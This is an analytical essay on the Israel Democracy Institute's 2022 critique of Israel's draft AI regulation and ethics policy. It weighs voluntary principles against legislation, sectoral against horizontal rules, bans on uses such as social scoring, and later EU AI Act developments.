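# The Israel Democracy Institute's critique of Israel's national policy on AI regulation and ethics

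## The government's 2022 draft and the institute that answered it

In October 2022 the Israeli government published its first draft policy on the regulation and ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). The drafters proposed voluntary tools, along with rules that each field's regulator would write where it saw a need, and advised against a general AI law for the time being. Researchers at the Israel Democracy Institute (IDI), an independent research institute, responded that December. They argued that voluntary principles cannot adequately protect people's rights and that Israel should regulate AI by legislation. The government adopted its final policy in December 2023.

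### How the draft came about

The Israeli Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology's *מדיניות רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית בישראל* ("Regulation and Ethics Policy in the Field of Artificial Intelligence in Israel", 2022) stems from Resolution 212, which the government passed on 1 August 2021 to promote innovation and strengthen the high-tech sector. One clause made the innovation minister responsible for leading government policy on AI, including regulation, data, ethics, international cooperation and the use of AI in the civilian public sector. The minister also had to draw up a national programme, taking into account internationally accepted principles such as those issued in 2019 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

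The minister, Orit Farkash-Hacohen, had her staff work with the economic law department of the Justice Ministry. Tom Dan of the Innovation Ministry and Yosef Gedalyahu of the Justice Ministry coordinated the work, and Amit Ashkenazi, a former legal adviser to the National Cyber Directorate, wrote a central part of the text. They produced a few pages of principles, which the minister published for public comment, and a professional annex of more than a hundred pages on Israeli law, foreign practice and the risks of AI. The Hebrew document is dated 30 October 2022. The government's English summary of the final policy dates the white paper 17 November 2022.

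The drafters could draw on several earlier studies with differing recommendations. In 2019 a subcommittee on AI ethics and regulation under Karine Nahon, part of a national initiative on intelligent systems, sorted uses of AI by risk. It recommended legislation for medium and high risks, standards for medium to low risks, and no legal limits for the lowest. In 2020 a committee under Orna Berry recommended that the state create a regulatory environment to enable and encourage AI. In 2022 researchers from Tel Aviv University, reporting to the Justice Ministry on AI in finance, advised against uniform principles for all uses "at this stage", but saw a need for coordination between regulators. The drafters' position on a general law was close to that of the Tel Aviv researchers.

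Farkash-Hacohen called the aim "responsible innovation". She meant a balance between protecting individuals from the harms of AI and promoting the technology, with a business environment that supports Israeli industry and research.

### Horizontal, sectoral and soft regulation

Three terms are central to much of the dispute. One is horizontal regulation, which means a single set of AI rules for all sectors. The main example in 2022 was the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act, which would cover every industry in the European Union and sort AI systems by risk.

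Under sectoral regulation, each field's regulator makes its own rules. Israel had taken this approach to driverless vehicles a few months before the draft appeared. A March 2022 amendment to the Traffic Ordinance requires companies to get a permit before testing these vehicles on the road and to meet safety and cybersecurity requirements while they operate there.

Soft regulation consists of tools that are not legally binding: ethical principles, voluntary standards, a regulator's recommendations, or rules that an industry writes for itself. The OECD's 2019 recommendations on AI are an example. All OECD member states adopted them, and several other countries followed.

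These terms describe two separate things, how widely a rule applies and whether it is binding. A sectoral rule can have the force of law, as the one on driverless vehicles does, and a horizontal instrument can be voluntary, as the OECD's is. The Israeli drafters wanted non-binding ethical principles for everyone, and beneath them sectoral rules that each regulator could make binding or not.

### What the drafters proposed

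The first principle in the 2022 draft was that Israel should not "at this stage" pass a single AI law covering all sectors. The Israeli Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology added that this might change as the technology matured and its implications became clearer. In place of such a law, regulators in areas such as health, transport and banking would each examine whether their sector needed specific rules. The draft included six guidelines for them.

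1. Any rule should answer a concrete need in the sector, and the regulator responsible for the sector should lead it, in line with a uniform government policy.
2. Rules should match those of leading countries and international organisations as far as possible. Israel should avoid requirements found nowhere else, except in unusual cases, because they could keep foreign systems out of a small market and make it harder for Israeli firms to export.
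3. The burden of a rule should follow the risk of the use. A system that recommends a film or a song differs in this respect from one that diagnoses a patient or decides on a loan.
4. In suitable cases regulators should consider soft tools, so as to encourage development while the technology is young.
5. Rules should develop in stages, stay neutral between technologies, and leave room for experiments.
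6. Regulators should consult industry, academia, civil society and others whom the rules would affect.

The drafters qualified the fourth guideline by writing that the greater the risk of a use, the more cautious a regulator should be about soft tools. They thought self-regulation in particular was suitable mainly where the risks are limited and the regulator and industry trust each other. They also distinguished supervised self-regulation, in which the industry writes the rules and the regulator enforces them, from the unsupervised form, in which a company holds itself to rules it has accepted.

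The drafters favoured running experiments in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a company gets temporary relief from some legal duties. The regulator keeps the trial small and short, and learns from how the technology behaves before settling on permanent rules. The annex also describes a "reverse sandbox" for fields that have no rules yet. A regulator with the legal power to do so adds temporary conditions to a risky new use and in return holds off on stricter permanent regulation. The drafters thought this could be useful for AI, since in many cases no existing regulation deals with its risks to rights.

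Alongside these guidelines stand six ethical principles, which the drafters adapted from the OECD's.

| Principle | What it asks of those who develop or use AI |
|---|---|
| Growth, sustainable development and Israeli leadership in innovation | Use trustworthy AI responsibly as a means to growth, social welfare and national leadership |
| The human at the centre | Respect the rule of law, fundamental rights and public interests, above all human dignity and privacy |
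| Equality and the prevention of wrongful discrimination | Take into account the need for equality and diversity, and the risk of bias against individuals or groups |
| Transparency and explainability | Take into account the need to tell people when they deal with AI or when it affects them, and to explain its decisions |
| Reliability, robustness, security and safety | Take into account the need for systems that work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk, and take reasonable measures to that end |
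| Accountability | Take responsibility for the proper working of the system and for the other five principles |

The drafters worded some principles more strongly than others. They wrote that the development and use of AI must respect rights in general, but asked people only to take "into account" the need to avoid discrimination and to provide explanations. They also made the duty to explain depend on how much a decision affects someone and on what the technology allows. These differences have little legal effect because none of the six principles is binding. The drafters stated that the principles have no legal status, do not replace existing law and are not an aid to interpreting it. Amir Cahane, a lawyer who summarised the draft in English and later co-signed the IDI opinion, found the principles in keeping with those adopted elsewhere in the world. He noted that the first principle adds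 a strategic aim, national leadership in the field, to the usual idea that AI should do good.

To keep dozens of separate decisions consistent, the drafters wanted a knowledge and coordination centre inside the Innovation Ministry, with help from the Justice Ministry. It would advise ministries and regulators, help them map the uses of AI in their fields, and propose updates to the policy. It would also run two forums, one for regulators and government experts and one for industry, academia, civil society and the public. The drafters did not propose that the centre license AI systems or punish violations. An interministerial team would develop a common risk-management tool so that regulators and companies could judge in the same terms whether a use is dangerous, though companies would not have to use it.

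### The law already in force

The drafters started from the premise that Israeli law generally applies to AI as it does to any other activity. The draft's annex goes through the main branches of law with examples.

Under the Protection of Privacy Law of 1981, anyone who collects personal data needs informed consent or a legal basis, and may use the data only for the purpose they collected it for. A company therefore cannot simply repurpose customer records to train a model. A law from 2000 forbids discrimination in products, services and entry to public places, and it can apply to a business whose AI system turns away customers because of, say, their religion or nationality. In contract law, the drafters thought a court could attribute an automated offer or acceptance to the business that runs the system, and that the duty of good faith might require the business to tell the other side that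 it is negotiating with a machine. Someone harmed by an AI system can sue for negligence, and the developer and user may share the liability.

It is less clear how far this protection goes. The discrimination law covers only the activities it defines. A negligence claim depends on whether the developer or user could and should have foreseen the harm, and the drafters described how hard it can be to predict what a learning system will do. They offered their examples as illustrations and left unresolved legal questions to the courts. They began the annex's legal survey expecting existing law, with suitable interpretation, to deal with a central part of the problems, but ended it by writing, more modestly, that existing law allows a certain response to some of them.

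Sectoral regulators could issue binding rules on AI wherever their statutory powers allowed, and the drafters did not ask them to wait. If a regulator lacked the power, or a rule was important enough to need a statute, the regulator would have to go to the Knesset, Israel's parliament, as the government had done for driverless vehicles.

The drafters also limited their policy to deciding whether and how to set rules for the private sector, although Resolution 212 had included civilian public bodies' use of AI in the minister's task. They noted that administrative law already governs how officials in ministries and other public bodies make decisions, with or without an algorithm. They announced separate work, led by the Justice Ministry, to help government lawyers apply that law.

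### The institute and its opinion

The Israel Democracy Institute describes itself as a non-partisan "think-and-do tank" that works to strengthen the foundations of Israeli democracy through research and contact with policymakers. It has received the Israel Prize for lifetime achievement, the country's most prestigious award. Its programme on democracy in the information age produced the response to the draft.

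The lead author, Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, is a senior fellow at the institute and a specialist in technology law and policy. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, she headed a team from government, industry, academia and civil society that drafted a new privacy law for Israel in 2018 and 2019. Her co-authors were Cahane, the lawyer Gadi Perl and Ori Freiman. The signature block lists three institutions under the four names. Their order suggests that Shwartz Altshuler and Cahane were in the IDI programme, Perl was at the Federmann centre for cyber-security research at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Freiman was at the Digital Society Lab of McMaster University in Canada.

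Shwartz Altshuler, Freiman and colleagues (2022) set out their critique in the 17-page *חוות דעת בעניין מסמך עקרונות מדיניות, רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית* ("Opinion on the Document of Principles of Policy, Regulation and Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence"), dated 24 December 2022. They addressed it to Danny Horin, acting legal adviser of the Innovation Ministry, and Yuval Roitman, who headed the Justice Ministry's group on regulation. Both had been closely involved in the drafting, and the minister had thanked them by name.

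The institute's response welcomed the draft as the government's first comprehensive treatment of AI and the problems it poses for regulators, and praised the professional work and the depth of the survey. It also remarked that, compared with documents from other countries, the draft was not innovative and did not try to be. The response focused on the regulatory scheme and added little on the six ethical principles, partly because its authors had dealt with some of them elsewhere. Perl and Shwartz Altshuler had published a study of algorithmic transparency that year, and Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler had a book on regulating AI in press.

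They had three main complaints about the draft. First, relying on soft and ethical regulation would open a needless gap between Israel and other developed countries. Second, the draft did not address the public sector, which would lead to duplication and contradictions. Third, it treated AI separately from related fields such as privacy and cyber security, where Israel could learn from its past regulatory failures.

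Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues overstate their first complaint on the opening pages. They say the draft calls for soft and ethical regulation "only", although it kept existing law in force and left sectoral regulators free to make binding rules. They describe the sectoral route correctly later, when they compare it with horizontal regulation.

The two sides also differed less over timing than the opening pages suggest. In his own preliminary remarks on the draft, Cahane agreed that it was "too early" for an Israeli AI Act, but objected that the drafters had done nothing to prepare one while other governments were already writing theirs. The joint opinion similarly ends with a call to use the soft tools to prepare a horizontal law that would give enforceable rights to decision subjects, the people about whom an AI system makes or supports a decision.

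## Whether AI rules should be voluntary or set by law

Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues thought ethical discussion was useful for identifying dangers but could not replace legislation. They warned that broad principles that companies may adopt or ignore could provide cover for a state that acknowledges a problem but provides no supervision or legal accountability to deal with it.

Like Cahane in his own post, they wanted the government to prepare a law rather than pass one immediately. They said it should use the "period of regulatory restraint" to work out legal positions and draft legislation, relying on soft regulation for flexibility in the meantime. Otherwise, they warned, market forces and judge-made law would regulate the field, and might do so badly. The opinion has no timetable, and it is unclear whether the specific bans it recommends were meant to wait for the general law.

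The drafters had said only that their position might change as the technology matured, so the disagreement was about whether the government should commit to a law in advance and start writing it.

In the annex, the Israeli Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology argued for waiting because legislation takes so long that a general law might no longer meet the needs that prompted it, and could lock in rules written for an earlier state of the technology. The ministry added that a technology is easier to regulate while it is young, but its consequences are then uncertain. By the time they are clear, the market may have settled and become hard to change. Where the law allows, the ministry therefore preferred instruments that are easy to revise, such as regulations and procedures, to primary legislation.

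This is a better argument against detailed statutes than for voluntary rules, since regulations can also be binding. The dilemma also gives a government reason to act early. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues thought much of the uncertainty had cleared by the end of 2022. Companies were selling text and image generators, biometric identification and medical aids, and the drafters had identified many of the difficulties.

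### Commercial goodwill

The institute's first argument for legislation can be set out in four steps.

1. Companies choose whether to follow voluntary principles, and the principles are loose enough to leave them room for interpretation.
2. Some principles coincide with commercial interests, but others can conflict with them.
3. When they conflict, some companies will put profit first.
4. Protecting people in those cases therefore requires binding rules.

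The opinion gives reliability as an example of a principle that companies follow in their own interest, since they want to sell stable products. It uses credit scoring as an example of a conflict between a company's interests and an ethical principle. Under the draft's principles, a company that builds a system to rate loan applicants should take equality into account. If the system is a "black box", whose reasoning people cannot follow, the company may neglect that principle, which carries no penalty, and discriminate between customers on forbidden grounds.

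The Israeli Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology had used the same example to support the opposite view. It assumed that developers of credit-decision systems want to make sure their systems do not discriminate so that people will use them, much as makers of driverless cars care about safety. In suitable cases, this interest could make binding rules unnecessary. The ministry saw other advantages in self-regulation: companies know more about the technology than regulators do, take on part of the responsibility for it, and know that the state will have to step in if their own rules fail.

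The drafters also admitted that self-regulation has weaknesses. An industry's rules may protect rights less well than the state's would, and enforcement is weaker or absent. Large companies may write standards that disadvantage small and new competitors. The drafters therefore wanted regulators to monitor how self-regulation works in practice.

The comparison with cars is not very convincing. A crash is visible and damages the manufacturer's reputation, whereas a loan applicant rejected by an AI system may never learn why. The developer's customer is also often the lender rather than the applicant.

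But the opinion's example leaves out Israel's 2000 anti-discrimination law, which already applies to the lender. The law covers banking, credit and insurance, and prohibits discrimination on grounds that include race, sex and age. A breach is a civil wrong, and in some cases a discriminatory result helps shift the burden of proof to the defendant. A lender that ignores the ethical principle may therefore be breaking the law.

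The harder problem is detecting discrimination. The drafters explained that removing religion or ethnic origin from the data does not stop a model from relying on a proxy for them, such as a home address. A model may find proxies that no human would notice, and developers may be unable to say how much weight it gave them. Israeli law also covers indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking criterion disadvantages a group, but the looser the link between the proxy and the group, the harder it is to prove that using the proxy was unlawful. An applicant who sees only their own refusal has little evidence of a pattern.

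New legislation could help by requiring lenders, before anyone sues, to test their systems, keep records of the results and tell applicants that a system took part in the decision. The institute asked elsewhere in its opinion for controls before and after algorithmic decisions, with transparency rights and remedies. A duty to explain each decision would achieve little where the developer cannot explain the model. Comparing approval rates between groups would still be possible, given data on who belongs to which group. The drafters noted that privacy law can obstruct the collection of balanced data, so a statute on testing might also have to address that obstacle.

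The case for compulsory testing holds even if lenders have good intentions. In the annex, the drafters described an American system that helped hospitals and insurers choose high-risk patients for a special care programme. It used past medical spending as a main sign of need. Black patients generally had lower spending, so they received lower scores and the system selected fewer of them, although nobody had set out to discriminate. A well-meaning lender could make the same kind of mistake and might not find it without testing.

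The opinion's other example is facial recognition. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues observed that a large, established company has different incentives from a small one whose business depends on a controversial technology. They wrote that Apple, Microsoft and IBM had adopted a voluntary moratorium on facial recognition, while Clearview AI continued to develop and market it.

The institute's list of companies is unreliable. Its footnote gives a different list from the text, naming Apple, Microsoft and Amazon. According to the headlines of the 2020 and 2021 news reports it cites, IBM left the facial-recognition market, Microsoft would not sell the technology to police, and Amazon extended a moratorium on police use of its software. None of the headlines mentions Apple, so its inclusion in both the text and the footnote appears to be an error. The footnote also says that about 24 law-enforcement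 bodies had used Clearview's products. The headline of the BuzzFeed report behind that figure refers to police in at least 24 countries, rather than 24 bodies, which makes the institute's point stronger.

The mistakes do not affect the main lesson of the example, that a pledge restrains only the companies that make it. But it is less useful as a criticism of the Israeli draft, because Clearview's customers in this case were police forces and the draft dealt with rules for the private sector. To stop Israeli police from using such a product, the state would have to regulate the police as well as the seller.

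Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues then warn of "ethics washing", the practice of encouraging lofty discussions about ethics to buy time and delay effective regulation. They cite academic work on the danger but no Israeli case, so they establish a risk without showing that Israeli companies were doing this. The risk still bears on the reasoning of the policy's drafters, who expected the prospect of state regulation to keep companies honest in regulating themselves. Companies have more reason to take that prospect seriously if the government is already preparing a law.

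### Sandboxes and red lines

Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues also argued that the draft's approach to managing risk needed legislation to support it. A regulatory sandbox, for example, attracts companies by relaxing their legal duties, so they have less to gain from joining if no law gives rights to the people AI makes decisions about or imposes duties on developers and users.

The drafters had partly anticipated this with their "reverse sandbox", which companies in fields without rules could join to avoid harsher regulation. But the sandbox works only if the regulator has the power to set conditions and the company believes stricter rules are a real possibility. The IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, thought in its analysis of the 2023 policy that some regulators might avoid enforcement on AI altogether if they lacked specific statutory authority.

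The institute's point applies mainly to fields with few existing rules, since banks and hospitals already have duties that a regulator could relax. It is also a weak reason to legislate by itself, because a parliament is unlikely to create duties only so that a regulator can suspend them. The European Commission's 2021 proposal offers a better reason, which is that the law would provide a standard for the trial. Companies would use the sandboxes to check whether their systems complied with the proposed AI Act.

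The argument about red lines is stronger, because a government managing risk has to decide which uses are too dangerous to allow. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues argued that a use could be banned because it severely harms rights or because it relies on immature technology. In the second case, the ban could be temporary. They included systems that claim to recognise emotions in this second group, citing a warning the British information commissioner issued that October.

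They collected precedents from several places.

| Where | Ban or restriction |
|---|---|
| European Commission's 2021 proposal | Social scoring, subliminal techniques that exploit human weaknesses, and real-time biometric identification for law enforcement |
| US federal bill, 2021 | Federal purchase or use of biometric systems unless a statute expressly allows it, with a loss of some federal funding for states and local bodies that use them |
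| Chinese draft rules on recommendation algorithms | Uses that may encourage internet addiction, especially among minors |
| Chile's constitution | Manipulation or misuse of the brain and the information in it by technological means |
| White House blueprint for an AI bill of rights, 2022 | A call to avoid continuous surveillance in certain contexts |
| UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, 2021 | A call to suspend AI uses that endanger human rights, including facial recognition and social scoring |

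Several of these were proposals or appeals rather than binding law. They show that governments and international bodies were discussing bans, but not that bans had become normal practice by 2022.

A red line needs legal force because a company can ignore a voluntary one, as the Clearview example illustrates. A sectoral regulator can prohibit something only within its own field and powers, and a system that scores citizens' general behaviour may fall outside every regulator's field and powers. The opinion overstates the point when it adds that Israel could not discuss red lines without declaring that it was heading towards regulation. The opinion also suggested basing that discussion on the draft's ethical principles, and a government can publish a list of uses it intends to forbid before any statute exists.

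The Israeli Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology did not rule out bans. The annex lists four ways a regulator may respond to a new technology: block it, let it in freely, apply existing rules, or write new ones. It also describes the European proposal's category of unacceptable risk. But the ministry named no use that Israel should prohibit. Cahane criticised this omission in his post, warning that private companies might develop systems that public authorities would later deploy.

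The joint opinion recommended adopting at least the prohibitions in the European proposal, particularly those on real-time biometric identification for law enforcement and on social scoring by public authorities, or by others on their behalf, to judge people's trustworthiness. It would allow exceptions only for national security, and only if security agencies used the systems proportionately and on the basis of need.

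They feared that if officials labelled unrelated events as matters of national security, a law full of such exemptions would let prohibited systems pass from the security services into civilian life. Israeli privacy and cyber-security law tends to exempt security agencies or give them easier terms. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the state used counter-terrorism surveillance tools, including phone tracking, for plainly civilian purposes. They also saw a strong temptation to use AI to give citizens a coronavirus risk score.

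This warning also applies to the exception they proposed. An agency could interpret "proportionate" and "on the basis of need" for itself, and the opinion does not name a court or other outside body that would have to approve each use. It also does not define the limits of national security. A ban drafted this way would stop an ordinary police or municipal system more reliably than a system that officials had presented as a security measure.

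### Israel as a backyard

The last argument looks abroad. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues feared that Israel could become a "backyard", a place where companies develop, test or deploy what other countries forbid. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. Europe and other developed countries are moving towards laws that restrict some AI systems.
2. If Israeli standards are lower, some of the forbidden activity may move to Israel.
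3. Exporters have to meet foreign standards anyway, so the people left with less protection will be Israelis.
4. Israeli legislation, and its bans in particular, should therefore be in harmony with what is accepted abroad, above all in Europe.

The Israel Democracy Institute stressed that laws can be in harmony without being identical. It accepted that a lower standard might encourage innovation, but doubted that all of that innovation would be desirable.

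The drafters agreed that outdated rules could expose people to harm from new technology and that Israel should match leading countries. But those countries differed: Europe was preparing a general law, while Britain, Japan and Singapore relied on other approaches. The drafters thought Israel could align the content of its rules, for example by following international technical standards, even if their legal form differed. That could work for product safety, but it is less suitable for a prohibition, because a voluntary version would leave the forbidden use lawful in Israel.

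The two sides' assumptions about exporters were compatible. The IAPP later predicted that contracts with foreign customers would do more than the government's policy to make Israeli companies adopt responsible practices. It also reported the argument that a rigid Israeli statute might fall out of step with changing foreign rules and burden companies that have to comply with both. Foreign contracts and foreign law may not protect an Israeli who deals with a system made only for the local market.

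It is harder to establish whether activity forbidden elsewhere would move to Israel. The opinion mentions Israeli companies' leading role in offensive cyber tools. In 2019, a UN expert had asked states to suspend the sale and use of such tools. The opinion also mentions binary options, which are bets on the price of an asset. Firms in Israel sold them to investors overseas until the Knesset made the business a crime. Both cases suggest that a controversial industry can grow where the law permits it. But these companies sold abroad, and much of the harm fell on foreigners, so the cases are weaker evidence that companies would use Israelis as test subjects.

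The institute relied on medical research for that. In *Implementation of data protection laws in the European Union and in California*, Yom-Tov and Ofran (2022) studied clinical trials around mid-2018, when the EU's privacy law took effect and, a few weeks later, California passed a similar one. They used the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization's registry platform and scientific papers describing trials. They found that the number of early-stage (phase 1 and phase 2) trials rose significantly in countries that did not follow these laws, with the largest rise in less free countries.

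Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues described this as experiments on people's private data having "leaked" out of Europe because of the new rules, and saw no reason to expect AI to be different. The study supports a more cautious claim, because Yom-Tov and Ofran reported an association, and a comparison over time cannot easily separate the effect of privacy laws from other reasons for moving a trial, such as cost or the growth of research in the receiving countries. AI also differs from drug testing in that a company can train a model in one country on data from another and offer it in a third, so it may not need to move at all. The study makes the backyard a plausible risk but does not show how large it would be in Israel.

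The opinion's other example shows unequal protection more directly, since it involves an Israeli authority rather than companies fleeing European law. In 2022 Israel's privacy regulator considered special duties for companies holding data from the EU, to satisfy the EU's requirements for data transfers without fully reforming Israeli privacy law. This would have raised standards for Europeans' data first, leaving it better protected in Israel than Israelis' own. The opinion calls this kind of result close to absurd.

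The comparison with Europe has changed since 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the EU published the Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026. Parts of the Act already apply, and it will take full effect in 2028. Its original prohibitions, which include social scoring and most real-time biometric identification by police in public places, have applied since February 2025.

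The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament adopted an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI in June 2026, and the EU Council gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), stand-alone systems in eight high-risk categories have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before, and other high-risk systems have until August 2028. Duties such as risk management and human oversight will still apply to the eight categories. Rules on telling people that they are dealing with AI took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned.

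In Europe, critics and defenders of the EU AI Act disagree about how demanding it should be. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and sets overly demanding requirements for high-risk systems, and that the amendment mostly provided more time without fixing this. The amendment loosened some rules, but Philip Haynes, an emeritus professor of public policy, points out in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that it also extended restrictions to non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

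The EU AI Act's prohibitions matter most to the institute's backyard argument. Since 2025, the Act has banned some uses of AI that companies could try to pursue outside the EU. When the institute wrote, this was only a forecast. The gap between Israel and the EU on credit scoring is smaller than the institute expected. The Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but as of December 2026, Europeans whom such a system denies a loan cannot yet rely on the duties attached to that classification, and Israelis have no such duties to rely on.

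The delays also give some support to the drafters' worry that legislation is slow and quickly becomes dated. More than six years will have passed between the Commission's proposal and the first high-risk duties. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Council and Parliament had to add a chapter during the negotiations on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If Israel had copied the whole proposal in 2022, its law would have lacked that chapter. However, the institute had asked Israel only to copy the bans and begin drafting the rest.

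## What the rules should cover and who should write them

The institute's opinion, by Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues, called for the policy to cover public bodies and for the Justice Ministry to lead it. It also called for the government to develop AI rules together with related laws, and to combine horizontal and sectoral regulation. Someone who preferred voluntary tools could still accept most of these recommendations.

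### Public bodies

The opinion gives four reasons against a policy for the private sector alone.

1. Public bodies develop, buy and use AI themselves. Their systems can affect people's dignity and equality when they allocate social benefits, assess taxes, enforce the law or play a part in legal proceedings.
2. Private systems raise public concerns, such as bias and loss of privacy. Even ordinary programming mistakes and negligence are hard to trace if a system is opaque.
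3. AI can injure people and damage property, so the state has to regulate it, and designing that regulation is itself a public activity.
4. Products and standards pass between the two sectors. The state shapes private products through its tenders and grants, and products made for companies end up in government offices.

The case for covering ministries in the same policy rests on the state's own use of AI and on the products it shares with the private sector. The state's use was likely to grow, since the Israeli Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology reported in the draft that work had begun on bringing AI into ministries. The drafters accepted that the state should regulate private AI, and the points about public concerns and physical harm support only that.

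Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues cited a chatbot that the Health Ministry used during the Covid-19 pandemic as an example of the state as a customer, but did not describe it. WhatsApp listed the ministry among the official bodies with a pandemic helpline on its service. It is unclear whether this was the same system. The example in the table is a chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and advises them what to do.

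| Question | The 2022 draft and existing law | The institute's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Must the ministry tell people they are talking to a machine? | A non-binding principle asks developers and users of AI to take this need into account | Yes, and people would have a remedy if it did not |
| What happens to the health details they type in? | Privacy law limits their use and requires notice; in 2022 the privacy regulator stated that the notice duty covers AI systems | The same law in an updated form, with provisions on data that government software collects |
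| What terms apply when the ministry buys the system? | Ordinary procurement law, since the policy covers the private sector | An updated procurement law, with standards for AI in tenders |
| Can the public find out that the system exists? | Regulators would map AI uses in their fields, but the planned steps include no public register | A horizontal law could require registration whatever the level of risk |
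| Can a person review what the chatbot decides? | Administrative law governs the ministry's decisions | Human approval or an appeal to a human, especially where the effect on someone's life may be significant |

The two approaches differ most on disclosure. The drafters wrote that an organisation may have an incentive to hide its use of a chatbot, sometimes to mislead the person talking to it. The approaches differ less on privacy, because a binding law already applied. Human review would matter little for a chatbot that only repeated official advice, but more for one that decided who could have a test. A simple scripted menu might not have counted as AI under the draft's definition, which refers to a high degree of independence.

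The best reply to the institute is that government use of AI needs its own policy. Administrative law requires a ministry to have legal authority for its decisions, follow a fair procedure and answer to the courts, while a company has much more freedom. The institute's own opinion cites such a policy, Canada's 2019 directive on automated decision-making, which applies to federal government bodies.

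The policy's drafters' separate work on government use of AI would only help ministries' lawyers. The drafters did not promise new rights for citizens or conditions for suppliers. A company selling the same chatbot to a ministry and a private clinic could also face two unrelated sets of demands, the kind of duplication and contradiction the institute feared. Two policies could avoid this if they shared a minimum standard for disclosure and testing, so the institute's argument supports coordination more than a single document.

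### Which ministry should lead

Resolution 212 had put the innovation minister in charge of AI policy. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues objected that the innovation ministry's purpose is to help industry advance, and called for the Justice Ministry to take over work on the framework legislation. They also thought the draft should have put protecting basic rights ahead of making Israel a world leader in technology or making government more efficient.

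The draft gives some support to their concern. The Israeli Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology wanted its coordination centre to be responsible for the economy-wide interest in encouraging AI, and the same centre would advise regulators considering whether to restrict it.

But the Justice Ministry had co-written the draft and was to assist the centre. The opinion does not identify anything the Justice Ministry would have written differently if it had been in charge. The Innovation Ministry also represented Israel in international AI forums, and any new lead ministry would still need its technical knowledge. Transferring the lead role would matter mainly when the two ministries disagreed.

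Other proposals divided the work differently. The Tachlith Institute, an Israeli policy institute that answered the same consultation jointly with the Federmann centre, wanted the Justice Ministry to guide the rest of government on legal questions about AI, and proposed a separate national regulator. In *Human, Machine, State*, Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler (2023) recommended making a unit within Israel's Regulatory Authority the AI regulator, at least for the first few years. This is compatible with the opinion, since one body can draft a law and another can supervise how it works.

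Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues also disputed the way the draft portrayed rights and innovation as being in tension. They argued, without citing evidence, that rules centred on rights give entrepreneurs certainty about what they may build and help them avoid developing harmful products.

The drafters agreed that certainty matters. They wrote that companies may hold back products for fear of future restrictions, and that the public may avoid a technology it does not trust. They expected a clear government policy to help with both problems without a general law.

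The Tachlith Institute likewise wrote that human rights and innovation go "hand in hand", and offered no data either. Yet it predicted that economy-wide regulation would significantly harm local industry. Its argument about trade is more specific. When the EU recognises a country's privacy law as adequate, companies there can receive data about Europeans more easily, which the institute considered critical for many Israeli firms. This is a reason to meet European standards, at least for companies that export.

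Legal certainty also doesn't require protecting rights, since a law that plainly permitted a harmful product would give investors certainty too. The claim that protecting rights produces more innovation still needs evidence. If anything, the study of clinical trials behind the institute's backyard argument suggests the opposite, and the institute conceded that lower standards might encourage some innovation.

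### Fit with other laws

Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues thought the drafters had treated AI regulation as a "bubble", even though it overlaps with the law on privacy, cyber security, competition, consumer protection, tax and elections. The overlap is clearest in privacy and cyber security, where a company that designs its systems to keep only the personal data it needs also leaves less for hackers to steal.

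The opinion says little about how the other fields overlap, but examples are easy to find. A fabricated video of a candidate could fall under both a rule on labelling AI content and the law on election propaganda. A company that holds most of the data in its market may be able to train better systems than its rivals, which could concern the competition regulator.

The Israel Democracy Institute feared that several regulators would end up with duplicate powers over the same system. It also thought Israel would miss the lessons of earlier technologies, which people first welcomed as liberating but which could end with the strongest taking everything. In its view, Israel's failure to regulate privacy and cyber security properly would prevent progress on AI as well.

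The charge that the drafters ignored related law is too strong. Their annex discusses privacy at length, along with contract, consumer and tort law, and they proposed a forum where regulators could deal with areas of friction. A better criticism is that they set out no programme for amending the statutes. The institute's argument could also lead to a long delay if Israel must repair its privacy and cyber law before it can regulate AI.

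Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues wanted existing statutes updated without waiting for a horizontal law. They asked the Justice Ministry to lead a revision of copyright, privacy, evidence and government procurement law, with a timetable. Their examples were the ownership of works made with AI, a duty to identify AI products as such to potential customers, and rules on the data collected by software that ministries use. They did not explain what should change in the Evidence Ordinance, where one question is how a court should treat the output of a system that nobody can explain. In their book, Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler added competition and consumer protection law to the list.

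As an example of the harm from missing copyright rules, the opinion cites the stock-photo company Getty Images, which banned AI-generated images in September 2022. The headline of the cited news report attributes the ban to fears of legal challenges. But Getty operates internationally, so clearer Israeli law would probably not have changed its decision.

The Tachlith Institute recommended a method, developed by the legal scholars Crootof and Ard, for deciding when a law needs to change. Officials first ask what a new technology has made uncertain. It may be unclear whether an existing rule applies, whether applying it would still serve its purpose, or whether the responsible body has the power and expertise to answer. Officials then allow the technology while they learn more, or restrict it if the known risk is serious. Finally, they extend the old law, write new rules or create a new regulatory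 system.

For an AI system that reads medical scans, for instance, the questions would be whether the rules on medical devices cover it and whether the Health Ministry is equipped to judge it. The institute lists laws to update but doesn't always identify what is wrong with them. Asking the same questions would have improved that list.

### Risks at each stage of development

Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues also found that the draft lacked a method for examining the ethical risks of different AI technologies. They proposed following a product along its "value chain" and reviewing it separately at each stage.

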